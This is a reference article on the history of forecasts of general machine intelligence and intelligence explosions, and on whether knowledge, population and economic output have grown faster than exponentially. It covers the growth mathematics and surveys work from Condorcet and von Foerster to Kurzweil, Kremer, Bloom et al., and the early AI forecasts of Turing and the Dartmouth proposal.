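# How expectations of machine intelligence became tied to the growth of knowledge and technology

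## What are the links between machine intelligence and progress?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines that can do what people do by thinking. Since the 1950s, many of its researchers have expected the work to lead to general machine intelligence, a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work, from proving theorems to planning experiments. The term for such a system in surveys of researchers is "high-level machine intelligence"; recent writers mostly use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Forecasts of its arrival have relied heavily on claims about broader progress. Some forecasters have argued from the growth of human knowledge and some from the falling price of computing. Many have added that intelligent machines would speed up science, including AI research.

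These arguments are hard to judge as a bundle, partly because their authors use the same few words for different things.

### The vocabulary

General machine intelligence is a level of ability, and researchers have no agreed way to measure it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defines "AI" as at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" as more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, exceeds that person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. Chalmers admits that these grades assume every mind can be placed on a single scale of intelligence, which many people doubt. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) observes that even people who think intelligence is real and important disagree about what it is. Ord contrasts most AI benchmarks, which count the tasks a system can do, with the view of the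 AI researcher François Chollet, who would measure how efficiently a system learns new ones.

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical run of rapid gains in which machines design better machines, which in turn design better ones. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines.

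Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems contribute to the design of their successors, might produce an intelligence explosion, but the term does not imply one. Ord applies it to a laboratory where humans still do almost everything as well as to one where AI does everything, and he includes cases where the gains soon fizzle out. In this broad sense, the process has already begun. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites AI companies' own reports that AI speeds up their internal research. It reserves the word "explosion" for a loop strong enough to accelerate progress with no growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers. The paper also acknowledges that the field has no common measure of how much AI research AI now does, so the companies' reports are weak evidence of the loop's strength. Investors have nonetheless given one start-up, Recursive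 Superintelligence, hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

General machine intelligence could also arrive without causing an intelligence explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) describes a future he calls the "intelligence fizzle". Engineers build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies achieve only slightly more than one, because earlier scientists have already made the easy discoveries. The machines cost more than they are worth, and life goes on much as before. In a case between fizzle and explosion, "intelligence combustion", AI gradually takes over more of the economy's mental work, and growth shifts quickly to a higher rate without running away.

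The fourth term, technological singularity, is the least settled. It usually means a point past which, according to its proponents, technological change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity can be a point at which a function's value goes to infinity, and some authors keep that meaning. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the term into discussions of machine intelligence in 1983. By 2009 it had at least nine meanings, according to *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009). Two of these are nearly opposite, since some writers use the term for ever faster technological growth and others for the moment when growth stops accelerating and starts to slow. Chalmers uses "singularity" as another name for Good's explosion. Readers of old forecasts therefore have to check what each forecaster meant by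 the word.

### Four claims about progress

Four different claims join machine intelligence to progress. The classification and its labels are this reference's own.

- The means claim says that accumulated knowledge or technology will make general machine intelligence possible. Chalmers makes it when he argues that our growing understanding of biological machinery, and our growing capacity to simulate it, will let us emulate a human brain.
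- The dating claim says that a trend in technology tells us when general machine intelligence will arrive. The roboticist Hans Moravec made it in 1988, as Prasad (2019), in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, recounts, by arguing from Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and similar trends that robots would out-reason people in roughly fifty years.
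- The effect claim says that intelligent machines will speed up science and technology. Chalmers, for instance, lists a cure for all known diseases among the possible benefits of an explosion.
- The feedback claim says that faster progress will produce better machines, which speed progress again. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a loop of this kind, in which AI systems improve the software that goes into training new AI systems.

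A person can consistently accept one of these links and reject another. For example, many predictions of when machine intelligence will arrive rest on the growth of hardware. *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, an online digest of a sceptical paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, gives 3,500 transistors for the best circuits of 1972 and 114 billion for those of 2022, about 33 million times as many. The digest also cites a finding by Thompson and colleagues that exponential improvements in hardware produced only linear gains in performance on problems such as chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. A reader who trusts that finding can accept the hardware figures and still deny that they measure intelligence.

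Whether progress looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord points out that chess Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. If a program's rating rises by the same amount every year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by the same factor every year, so the same progress is linear in Elo and exponential in the odds. The sceptic is still right that cheaper transistors do not entail more intelligent machines, but the contrast between fast hardware growth and slow gains in performance may be partly due to the choice of units.

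Chalmers accepts the means claim and the feedback claim but not the dating claim. He thinks hardware trends are a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive, because the main bottleneck in AI has been finding the right algorithms. In 2010 he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he still defends the argument that an intelligence explosion would follow once such a machine exists.

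An intelligence explosion does not require past progress to have been accelerating. Good's argument starts from a machine that can design better machines than its designers can, and it would still hold if technology had advanced at a constant pace for the previous thousand years. Yudkowsky insists that an intelligence explosion and a general speed-up of the economy are different theses. He had made the point more sharply in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2007), which sorted writers on the singularity into three schools: those who stress accelerating change, those who stress the impossibility of predicting what minds smarter than ours would do, and those who stress the intelligence explosion. He argued that the three views support each other in their modest forms but contradict each other in their strong forms. For example, a forecaster who extends Moore's law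 to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, assumes that those machines would not change the pace of chip-making. Under the explosion thesis, they would. Anyone who expects an explosion therefore can't rely on the trend after general machine intelligence arrives, even if the trend seems to predict when that will happen.

The effect claim can also be true without the feedback claim. Machines could transform medicine and materials even if each round of improvement in AI yielded less than the round before. The reverse is not possible, because feedback requires machines to speed up at least one science, AI research. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Yudkowsky discusses, modelled an economy staffed by software copies of human brains and concluded that its output would double in a matter of months. His model included no mind smarter than an existing human.

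Feedback may also occur in some industries but not others. Forethought distinguishes feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, since each round requires training a new model, and the chip production loop has the longest, since each round requires building factories.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Most claims about when machine intelligence will arrive assume exponential growth, while the most dramatic claims about feedback assume hyperbolic growth. The two are easy to confuse because people in conversation often use "exponential" to mean "fast".

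Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A quantity that doubles every two years doubles ten times in twenty years, and so grows by a factor of 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 1,024, about a thousandfold. In hyperbolic growth the doubling time shrinks, and it shrinks so quickly that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Let the first doubling take two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and so on, each taking half as long as the last. Then all the doublings together, however many there are, take

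2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years,

and the quantity passes every finite level before the four years are up.

| Years elapsed | Doubling every 2 years | Doublings of 2, 1, 0.5, … years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | no finite value |
| 20 | 1,024 | no value |

The columns agree at every doubling for the first two years. The hyperbolic quantity reaches a thousand times its starting value about a day and a half before the four-year mark, and a million times about two minutes before. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, used this sequence in 1985 to describe machines that design their own faster processors.

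A single equation covers both cases. Let A be the quantity and dA/dt its rate of change, and suppose that

dA/dt = k·A^r,

where k is a positive constant and r says how strongly the current level drives further growth. If r = 1, the rate is proportional to the level and A grows exponentially, as A(t) = A₀·e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting value. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, and at r = 0 it is a straight line. Once r exceeds 1, by however little, the curve becomes a hyperbola that goes to infinity at the date A₀^(1−r) / (k(r−1)). The smooth curve through the last column of the table has r = 2, k = ¼ and A₀ = 1, which puts the infinity at year 4, and its solution is A(t) = 4/(4 − t). A good deal of the later argument about explosions is over the size of r, or of something that plays the same part.

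We can't tell from exponential or faster-than-exponential growth alone whether anything dramatic will happen. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of a savings account at 1 per cent interest, which grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly rich. At that rate the money doubles about once every seventy years. Ord imagines a capability that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the one after that, and so on. It would eventually overtake any exponential, but it would still be finite on every date. Someone who saw only those three months of figures could easily mistake this for growth towards a singularity.

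People who work on these models seldom mean the infinity as a literal prediction, and Ord is not sure that any of them believe in it. They expect the curve to fit for a while, perhaps across a very large range of capability, until growth meets some limit that the equation leaves out.

### What counts as a historical link

Ideas about accelerating progress and ideas about intelligent machines have often appeared in the same decades, and sometimes in the same books, but this is weak evidence that one led to the other. Sandberg complains that writers on the singularity conflate elements that probably, though not necessarily, occur in parallel, and historians of the subject can make the same mistake. A stricter test is whether an author used a claim about progress as a reason for a forecast about machines. The best evidence is an explicit statement by the author that the forecast rests on that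 claim. It also helps to check whether the author changed the forecast after giving up the claim.

In a 1996 article, Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, based only on the regular doubling of computing speed. Chalmers notes that the article is now labelled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky's later work endorses neither the date nor the argument from hardware.

Vinge (2005) also links machine intelligence to progress, but conditionally. In slides for a conference talk, he asks the audience to assume that exponential improvement in computation continues for a few more decades, and then presents creativity and intellect beyond the human level as the essential result. More recently, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* (2026) that the chance is above 60 per cent that an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement by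 the end of 2028. He says he reached this view reluctantly, from publicly available information. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* lists some of his evidence. On MLE-Bench, a test built from data-science competitions, the top score rose from 16.9 to 64.4 per cent. On an internal Anthropic task, making a small training program run faster, the average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. Outsiders may discount the second figure because Anthropic measured it on its own test, but Clark is still clearly basing his forecast on the trend.

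Other documents are weaker evidence than they seem. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which appeared to be approaching some essential singularity in human history. Writers on machine intelligence often quote the sentence, but it does not mention the subject. Citations are also limited evidence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Good's article and a 1951 text by the computing pioneer Alan Turing. This documents a line of descent from those works, but establishing whether a forecast depends on them requires examining its argument.

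Even a precise match between two authors' ideas can be a coincidence. Ord proposed and justified an equation in which growth outruns any exponential without reaching infinity. He later found that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had suggested the same equation, for the same reason, in 2003. If Ord hadn't explained this in a footnote, a historian would very likely have concluded that Kurzweil influenced him.

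In his article on the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who died in 1794, Prasad credits him with the first intelligence explosion hypothesis. Prasad defines the hypothesis roughly as the idea that accelerating growth in knowledge and technology radically changes humanity. This definition builds in the link to progress, and it is broad enough to include a theory whose intelligent agents were human voters. Condorcet expected knowledge and education to improve each other, and he predicted longer lives and better minds. But Prasad says Kurzweil made those predictions independently two centuries later.

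## Does knowledge grow faster and faster?

Condorcet wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* in 1793 and 1794, while hiding from the revolutionary government, and it came out in 1795, after he had died in prison. It divides history into ten epochs, the last of which is the future. Prasad notes that Condorcet saw it as an outline for a larger book that would contain the proofs. He never wrote that book, so we have his reasons for expecting progress to accelerate but not the proofs.

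Condorcet gives his reasons in the tenth epoch, excerpted in an online sourcebook as *The Future Progress of the Human Mind*. He thought that even in the most enlightened countries, hardly one talented man in fifty got the education he needed to use his talent. Universal schooling would therefore multiply the number of discoverers. Their discoveries would in turn improve schooling, because scientists keep finding general principles that organise scattered facts, which lets ordinary students grasp truths that once took a profound thinker. Prasad reports Condorcet's example that a typical school-leaver of the 1790s could know more mathematics than Newton had. Because each of these causes strengthens the others, Condorcet expected them to "acquire a constantly growing momentum".

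This is an early form of the feedback claim, with schools in the place of machines. But some of the gains can happen only once. Educating all the talented people instead of one in fifty multiplies the number of discoverers by fifty, and after that any further growth has to come from a larger population or better methods. Condorcet considered that methods might run out, and answered that simpler and more general ones would then appear. Economists have since been able to check that answer against data. Condorcet expected machines to save labour and supplement workers' strength and skill, but he did not suggest that a machine might make a discovery.

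Prasad's case for Condorcet as the first theorist of an intelligence explosion rests on an essay about voting from 1785, and in particular on a result now known as the jury theorem. Suppose that n voters, an odd number, must decide whether a statement is true, and that each of them is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k)·p^k·(1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2,

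where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right 75.3 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 voters 97.9 per cent. As n grows, P approaches 1. Prasad calls this limit "Condorcet's singularity" and embeds it in a loop: better collective judgement improves teaching, which raises p, and improves technology and health, which raises n.

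A probability cannot exceed 1, so the gains from adding voters must eventually shrink. The first ten voters added to a single voter raise the accuracy by 15 points, the next ninety raise it by almost 23, and everyone else on Earth could add only the last 2.1. Growth that slows as it nears a ceiling is close to the opposite of an explosion. Prasad might reply that the ceiling applies to each judgement and that a society can keep making correct judgements about new questions without limit. That is true, but then the explosive growth must come from the loop, which the theorem does not describe because it includes neither time nor a rate of growth. The theorem also implies that adding voters can reduce accuracy. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, 101 voters reach the correct verdict about 2 per cent of the time.

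The theory does not involve machines either, so at most Condorcet anticipated the form of a later argument about them. Prasad attributes the repeated rediscovery of Condorcet's ideas to the lack of English translations, which suggests that the later authors did not draw on his work.

### Von Neumann's conversation

Von Neumann's remark about an approaching singularity, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue, has an even looser connection with intelligent machines. It comes from a conversation recalled in Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam gives no date or argument, and does not make clear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". Just before this, he quotes von Neumann's fear that people might lose their present curiosity about science, so von Neumann was not obviously predicting that the growth of knowledge would accelerate for ever.

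*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) quotes the passage and comments that von Neumann appears to have meant ordinary progress, without superhuman intellect. Vinge had no reason to understate the remark's relevance, since he was looking for forerunners of his own view that superhumanly intelligent machines would bring about the singularity.

Von Neumann's published views fit Vinge's reading. In his 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?", which Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018) reposts with annotations, he took an "accelerating industrial revolution" for granted and worried about politics. He wrote that until the early twentieth century new technology could spread over ever more territory, which had worked as a safety factor, but that the globe had since become too small and too poorly organised for the technologies on it.

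### Counting papers

Unlike Condorcet and von Neumann, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price tried to measure the growth of knowledge. He counted scientists and their publications. *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (Price, 1965) reported that both counts had doubled every 10 to 15 years from Newton's time almost to Price's own. Twenty doublings in a little under 300 years amount to growth by a factor of about a million.

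Price also explained this growth in terms of citations. An average paper has attracted about one citation a year for as long as anyone has counted, and a new paper contains about twelve citations. Each existing paper therefore leads to a twelfth of a new one every year, and the literature grows by about 8 per cent. At that rate it would double in nine years, which is slightly faster than it actually did. This is the case r = 1 in the growth equation dA/dt = k·A^r. New science grows out of old science, as Condorcet thought, but on Price's figures science grew enormously without doubling any faster.

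His best-known aphorism, from *Little Science, Big Science*, is that 80 to 90 per cent of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive now. Under steady exponential growth this share is constant, so it isn't evidence that something extraordinary is happening in the present. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and each lives for 45 years after joining the profession, seven-eighths of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive at any given time, whether in 1800 or today.

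Price knew that papers are also a doubtful measure of knowledge. He estimated that in a country with a million publishing scientists, about a thousand would produce half the literature and 70 to 80 per cent of the important content. The size of that core is the square root of the total number of scientists, so it would double only every 20 to 30 years. He also conjectured that a field's stature follows the logarithm of its number of authors or journals, much as the loudness we hear follows the logarithm of a sound's intensity. If he was right, stature grew only linearly during three centuries of exponential growth in papers.

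Price did not expect the exponential to last. Growth in a finite world usually follows an S-shaped or logistic curve, which Ord obtains by subtracting a small term from the exponential equation:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/M,

where M is the ceiling. While A is a hundredth of M, the growth rate is within one per cent of the exponential rate, and nobody looking at the data could tell the two curves apart. At half of M the growth rate has halved. Price thought that the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had begun to bend away from the exponential around 1950, and that the old pattern would break down there within another 30 to 45 years. He allowed that developing countries might keep up the rate for the world as a whole.

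The scientific literature has kept growing for longer than predicted. *The Price of Big Science*, by Wagner and Kim, found that the output of publications still appeared to follow an exponential. *Growth rates of modern science*, by Bornmann and Mutz (2015), used data up to 2012 and found that the growth rate had risen in steps, from below 1 per cent a year until the middle of the eighteenth century, to 2 to 3 per cent until the period between the world wars, and to 8 to 9 per cent after that. But these rates came from counting the older works that later papers cite, and scientists stop citing most old papers, which may explain part of the apparent acceleration. When Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2021) counted publications directly in several databases, they found average growth of 4.1 per cent a year, a doubling every 17 years. Counts of papers are therefore good evidence of long exponential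 growth but only weak evidence of anything faster.

### The doomsday equation

For growth faster than exponential, the famous case is a paper about population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of the number of people in the world, from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists normally assume that crowding slows a population down. The three authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, proposed that creatures able to communicate are an exception. A larger human population can form a larger coalition against nature, so each additional person makes the others slightly better at surviving. With N for the population, their assumption gives

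dN/dt = a·N^(1 + 1/k),

and the best fit put k at 0.99. The exponent is then 2.01, so the growth is hyperbolic. The solution is

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the calendar year. Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains until 2026.87, as in the 2, 1, 0.5, … sequence. The estimates deviated from this curve by about 7 per cent on average. Von Foerster and colleagues added that Charlemagne, with the population figures available in his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

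The decimal 0.87 falls on 13 November, which is a Friday in 2026 and was von Foerster's birthday. The fit had an uncertainty of plus or minus five and a half years, so the exact day was showmanship. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern asks whether the article was a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never wrote about demography again, but the data and the fit were real.

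The paper belongs to the history of ideas about knowledge because the authors concluded from the fit that technology had always kept pace with the number of people, a principle they called "adequate technology". Their reason was that population had stayed close to one smooth curve through several technological revolutions in two thousand years. But they had data only on population, and the fit would look the same if population had grown for some other reason. They also noted that the curve fails when extended far enough into the past, since it puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

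For three decades after publication, the forecast stayed close to the actual population. The mathematician Brad Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that the population was slightly ahead of the curve in 1994, while IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says it began falling behind in about 1993. Either way the gap was small, since the formula gives 5.6 billion for the start of 1994, about what demographers now estimate. After that, the forecast quickly outgrew the population. For the start of 2024 the formula gives 63 billion, while the United Nations (2024) counted 8.2 billion.

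World population growth began to slow long before the change was visible in the totals. Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, dates the peak growth rate to 1963, at just over 2 per cent a year, and by 2020 the rate was below 1 per cent. The United Nations expects world population to reach about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline a little. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said of von Foerster, "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." Von Foerster's formula had fit two thousand years of population growth, and nothing in that fit indicated that it would stop holding three years later.

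### Kurzweil's law and its charts

A believer in accelerating knowledge could reply that technology may go on accelerating after population has stopped. Ray Kurzweil makes the broadest claim of this kind in his essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns" (2001) and his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He treats biological evolution and technology as a single process that uses the products of each stage to build the next. For example, engineers used early computers to design later ones. Because the tools keep improving, he argues, each stage takes less time than the last, and the rate of progress itself grows exponentially. Success also attracts money and people, which Kurzweil thinks makes the exponent rise as well.

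His most quoted figure is that the twenty-first century will contain 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. It seems to follow from his estimate that the rate doubles every decade. Ten years at twice the rate of 2000, then ten at four times that rate, and so on up to 1,024 times, come to

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

The sum is correct, but everything in it depends on the doubling, and "progress" has no unit in which anyone could measure that.

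Kurzweil's evidence for the doubling consists largely of charts of great events, such as the first cells, the first mammals, farming, printing and the computer. For each event he plots how long ago it happened against how long the next one took to arrive, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fall near a straight line, and the gaps between events seem to shrink in proportion to how long ago the events happened. To answer the charge that he had chosen events to suit his theory, he repeated the exercise in 2005 with fifteen lists by different authors and institutions, and found a similar line.

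The spacing of the scale can produce such a line by itself. Suppose a chronicler knows nothing about acceleration but remembers recent things better, so she picks one event from about 10 years ago, one from 100, one from 1,000 and one from 10,000. The gaps between them are 90, 900 and 9,000 years, which form a straight line to the present on Kurzweil's axes. A chronicler with the same habits in 1800 would have drawn the same line leading to 1800. Using fifteen lists does not correct for this if all the compilers favour recent events, as most people do. An encyclopaedia contains more about the last century than about any century of the Stone Age, partly because more happened and partly because more evidence survives.

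The charts still contain some information. Single-celled life existed for billions of years before animals appeared, while only a few thousand years separate the first writing from the first computer. The way people remember the past can't account for that difference. But how quickly the gaps shrink, and whether they keep shrinking, depends on which recent inventions someone considers as important as the first cell.

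Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, had gathered most of the lists that Kurzweil used, but drew a different conclusion from them. In a 2002 article on the growth of complexity, he assumed that all milestones are equally important and defined importance as the jump in complexity multiplied by the length of the calm that follows, so shorter gaps mean larger jumps. He found that the resulting series fitted a logistic curve as well as an exponential one. On the logistic curve, change is fastest around the end of the twentieth century and slows afterwards. In "The Singularity Myth" (2006), he objected that nothing in nature follows an exponential forever and that Kurzweil had mistaken the lower half of an S-curve for the whole.

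Modis's argument for his own forecast relies on the same subjective lists as Kurzweil's, and on a definition of complexity that nobody can check independently. His criticism of Kurzweil is stronger, because an S-curve looks like an exponential below its midpoint. Charts that end in the present therefore cannot distinguish the two forecasts, let alone establish a law.

### A million years of economic growth

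Economists have looked for acceleration in figures that do have units. Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, went back to one million BC and asked why growth should speed up at all. His answer starts from two assumptions. Ideas are free to share, so if every person has the same small chance of inventing something, technology A grows at a rate proportional to population P:

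(dA/dt)/A = g·P.

For most of history, Kremer also assumes, people lived as Malthus described. Better technology raised the number of people that the land could feed, population grew until income fell back to subsistence, and living standards stayed put. In that case P is proportional to a power of A, say A^b. The growth rate of population is then b times the growth rate of technology, and putting the two together gives

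dP/dt = b·g·P².

Von Foerster and colleagues had found the same exponent of 2 by fitting a curve. Kremer thus supplied a mechanism for the doomsday equation, in which a larger population produces more knowledge, which lets the population grow further.

As Ord summarises the result, population growth over the last million years was roughly proportional to the size of the population at the time. Kremer also tested the idea in a way that does not require a long data series. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the inhabited world into separate regions. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans reached them. The order matched the prediction. The Old World was ahead of the Americas, followed by Australia and then Tasmania, and on tiny Flinders Island the people had died out. There are only five cases, and the regions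 differed in many ways besides size, including their crops and animals. This is still better evidence than another fitted curve, because the prediction could easily have failed.

The long series is itself uncertain, because there were no censuses in 5000 BC and the standard figures for early population are educated guesses by historians and archaeologists. Ben Garfinkel argued in "Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?" (2020) that the data before about 1500 are too poor to support a smooth hyperbola. He argued that a long period of slow growth followed by a single great change, the Industrial Revolution, would explain most of the reliable data.

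Robin Hanson had already shown that the data could also fit a pattern in which growth accelerates only in occasional jumps. In "Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes" (2000), he fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a few successive exponentials. The economy doubled about every 200,000 years when people lived by hunting, about every 900 years under farming, and in roughly a decade under industry. The doubling time is constant within each mode, so all the acceleration happens in the two transitions, each of which made growth a hundred times faster or more. Hanson wrote that another such jump would make the economy double within weeks or days, and that the pattern "weakly" suggested one within a century. His caution was justified, because he was extrapolating from only two jumps.

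Kremer's hyperbola and Hanson's steps fit the past about equally well but have different implications for the present. If growth follows a hyperbola, it should have been speeding up noticeably over the last fifty years. Under Hanson's scheme, the growth rate can stay steady for generations until something starts a new growth mode.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman tried to make the hyperbolic view more testable by adding random shocks that push growth up or down and linger for a while. He fitted the resulting model to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In most simulated futures, output goes to infinity, with a median date of 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods, not as a literal forecast. He also showed that the model can end in collapse once natural resources enter the equations.

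He also checked how surprising each period of history would have been to someone who knew only the earlier data. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model allowed for, and growth in recent decades was slower. These errors suggest that growth has been less smooth than in the equation, which is what Hanson's version implies. They also make the median date hard to rely on. World output grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and about 3 per cent in the 2010s. Growth would have to speed up again for output to follow the extrapolation to infinity in the 2040s, and it had not begun to do so when Roodman made the extrapolation.

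### More researchers for the same progress

The slowdown in population accounts for part of this, but Kremer's loop has another link that may have weakened, the one from people to ideas. He assumed that a given number of people always raises technology by the same percentage. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) tested that assumption in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They began with an identity:

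growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so that a pay rise would not count as extra research effort. They could then calculate research productivity for any product whose improvement can be measured well.

Moore's law is their best-known example. From the early 1970s the doubling came about every two years, a growth rate of some 35 per cent a year. Maintaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as at the start. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of about 18, halving roughly every ten years. The steady trend that many forecasters extend into the future depended on a rapidly growing number of researchers, because progress was rapidly becoming harder.

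Bloom and his colleagues found declines in farming and medicine too. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that the number of researchers had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. As a result, growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and machines do not explain, had fallen. Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) puts the turning point around 1970, with total factor productivity growing only about a third as fast from then to 2014 as it had from 1920 to 1970.

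The size of these declines depends on how progress is measured. Bloom and his colleagues count each doubling as one unit of progress, whether it adds a thousand transistors to a chip or a billion. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity in the chip industry has risen sharply. Percentage growth is the right measure for testing whether a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth, and the results show that they cannot. The results do not show that scientists have become less able or that they are making fewer useful discoveries in total.

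The findings of Bloom and his colleagues also bear on Condorcet's reply to the fear that methods might run out. New methods did arrive, and chip designers in 2014 had software that did not exist in 1971. But better tools did not offset the growing difficulty of the problems, at least in the fields the study examined. Progress kept its pace as long as the number of researchers kept growing.

### Which measures accelerated

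Some of these series can fairly be described as growing "faster and faster" for part of their history. A series passes the test in the table only if its doubling time became shorter. Exponential growth alone is not enough, because its doubling time stays constant.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World population | Antiquity to about 1963 | Became much shorter |
| World population | Since 1963 | Has become longer |
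| World output | Prehistory to the mid-twentieth century | Became much shorter, smoothly or in steps |
| World output | Since the 1960s | Has become longer |
| Scientific papers | About 1660 to the 2010s | Roughly steady, perhaps shorter after 1945 |
| Transistors per chip | Early 1970s to 2014 | Steady, with 18 times the researchers |
| Lists of milestones | Origin of life to the present | Shorter, by an amount that depends on the list |

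Growth in population and output, the two clear cases of acceleration, slowed within a few years of each other, and Kremer's model may explain why. Better technology once led to more people, who produced more technology. In the twentieth century, people in richer countries began to have fewer children, so greater wealth no longer led to more inventors.

In his essay *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) calls 1960 the year the singularity was cancelled. He labels the essay very speculative and credits it largely to conversations with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He also suggests how the singularity could come back. If AI systems can do research, money can buy researchers directly, without waiting for anyone to be born and educated, and the old feedback loop would resume. The history of acceleration gives this idea some support, because growth sped up when ideas could increase the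 number of minds. But that history doesn't show when the loop might resume, and artificial researchers would face the same rising difficulty that Bloom and his colleagues found for human ones.

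## Why did AI's founders expect general intelligence within a generation?

The founders of AI made their boldest forecasts around 1960, when world population and output were growing at close to their fastest rates. Most based their forecasts on what their first programs could do. Hardly any argued from the growth in population and output, though they could have.

### Turing's storage estimate

Alan Turing made one of the first dated predictions about machine intelligence in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). He described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years a machine would play well enough that an average interrogator would identify it correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes of questions. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI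 predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) restates this as a 30 per cent pass rate by 2000. This standard is modest compared with general machine intelligence. In a BBC discussion in 1952, Turing said that a machine would need at least a hundred years to stand a chance with no questions barred.

His reasons concerned storage and programming. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing favoured the low end, and thought that 10⁹, about 125 megabytes, would be enough for the game. Engineers could already build a store of 10⁷, so they had to enlarge it a hundredfold, which he expected them to manage. He did not think the machines needed to be any faster. The main problem was to write the program. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate

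60 programmers × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits.

Turing estimated that sixty people could fill the machine's memory with programs in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He hoped for a faster method and suggested building a simple machine that could learn as a child does.

This is a means claim, since more memory was supposed to make the program possible. But Turing did not get his date by extending a trend. If the fifty years came from a calculation, it was probably the one about programmers. By 2000 an ordinary home computer had about 10⁹ binary digits of memory, but nobody had written the program.

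### Arguments from early programs

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon applied for money for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, in a proposal that gave AI its name. They wrote that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of them. Researchers who believed this had little reason to wait for better hardware.

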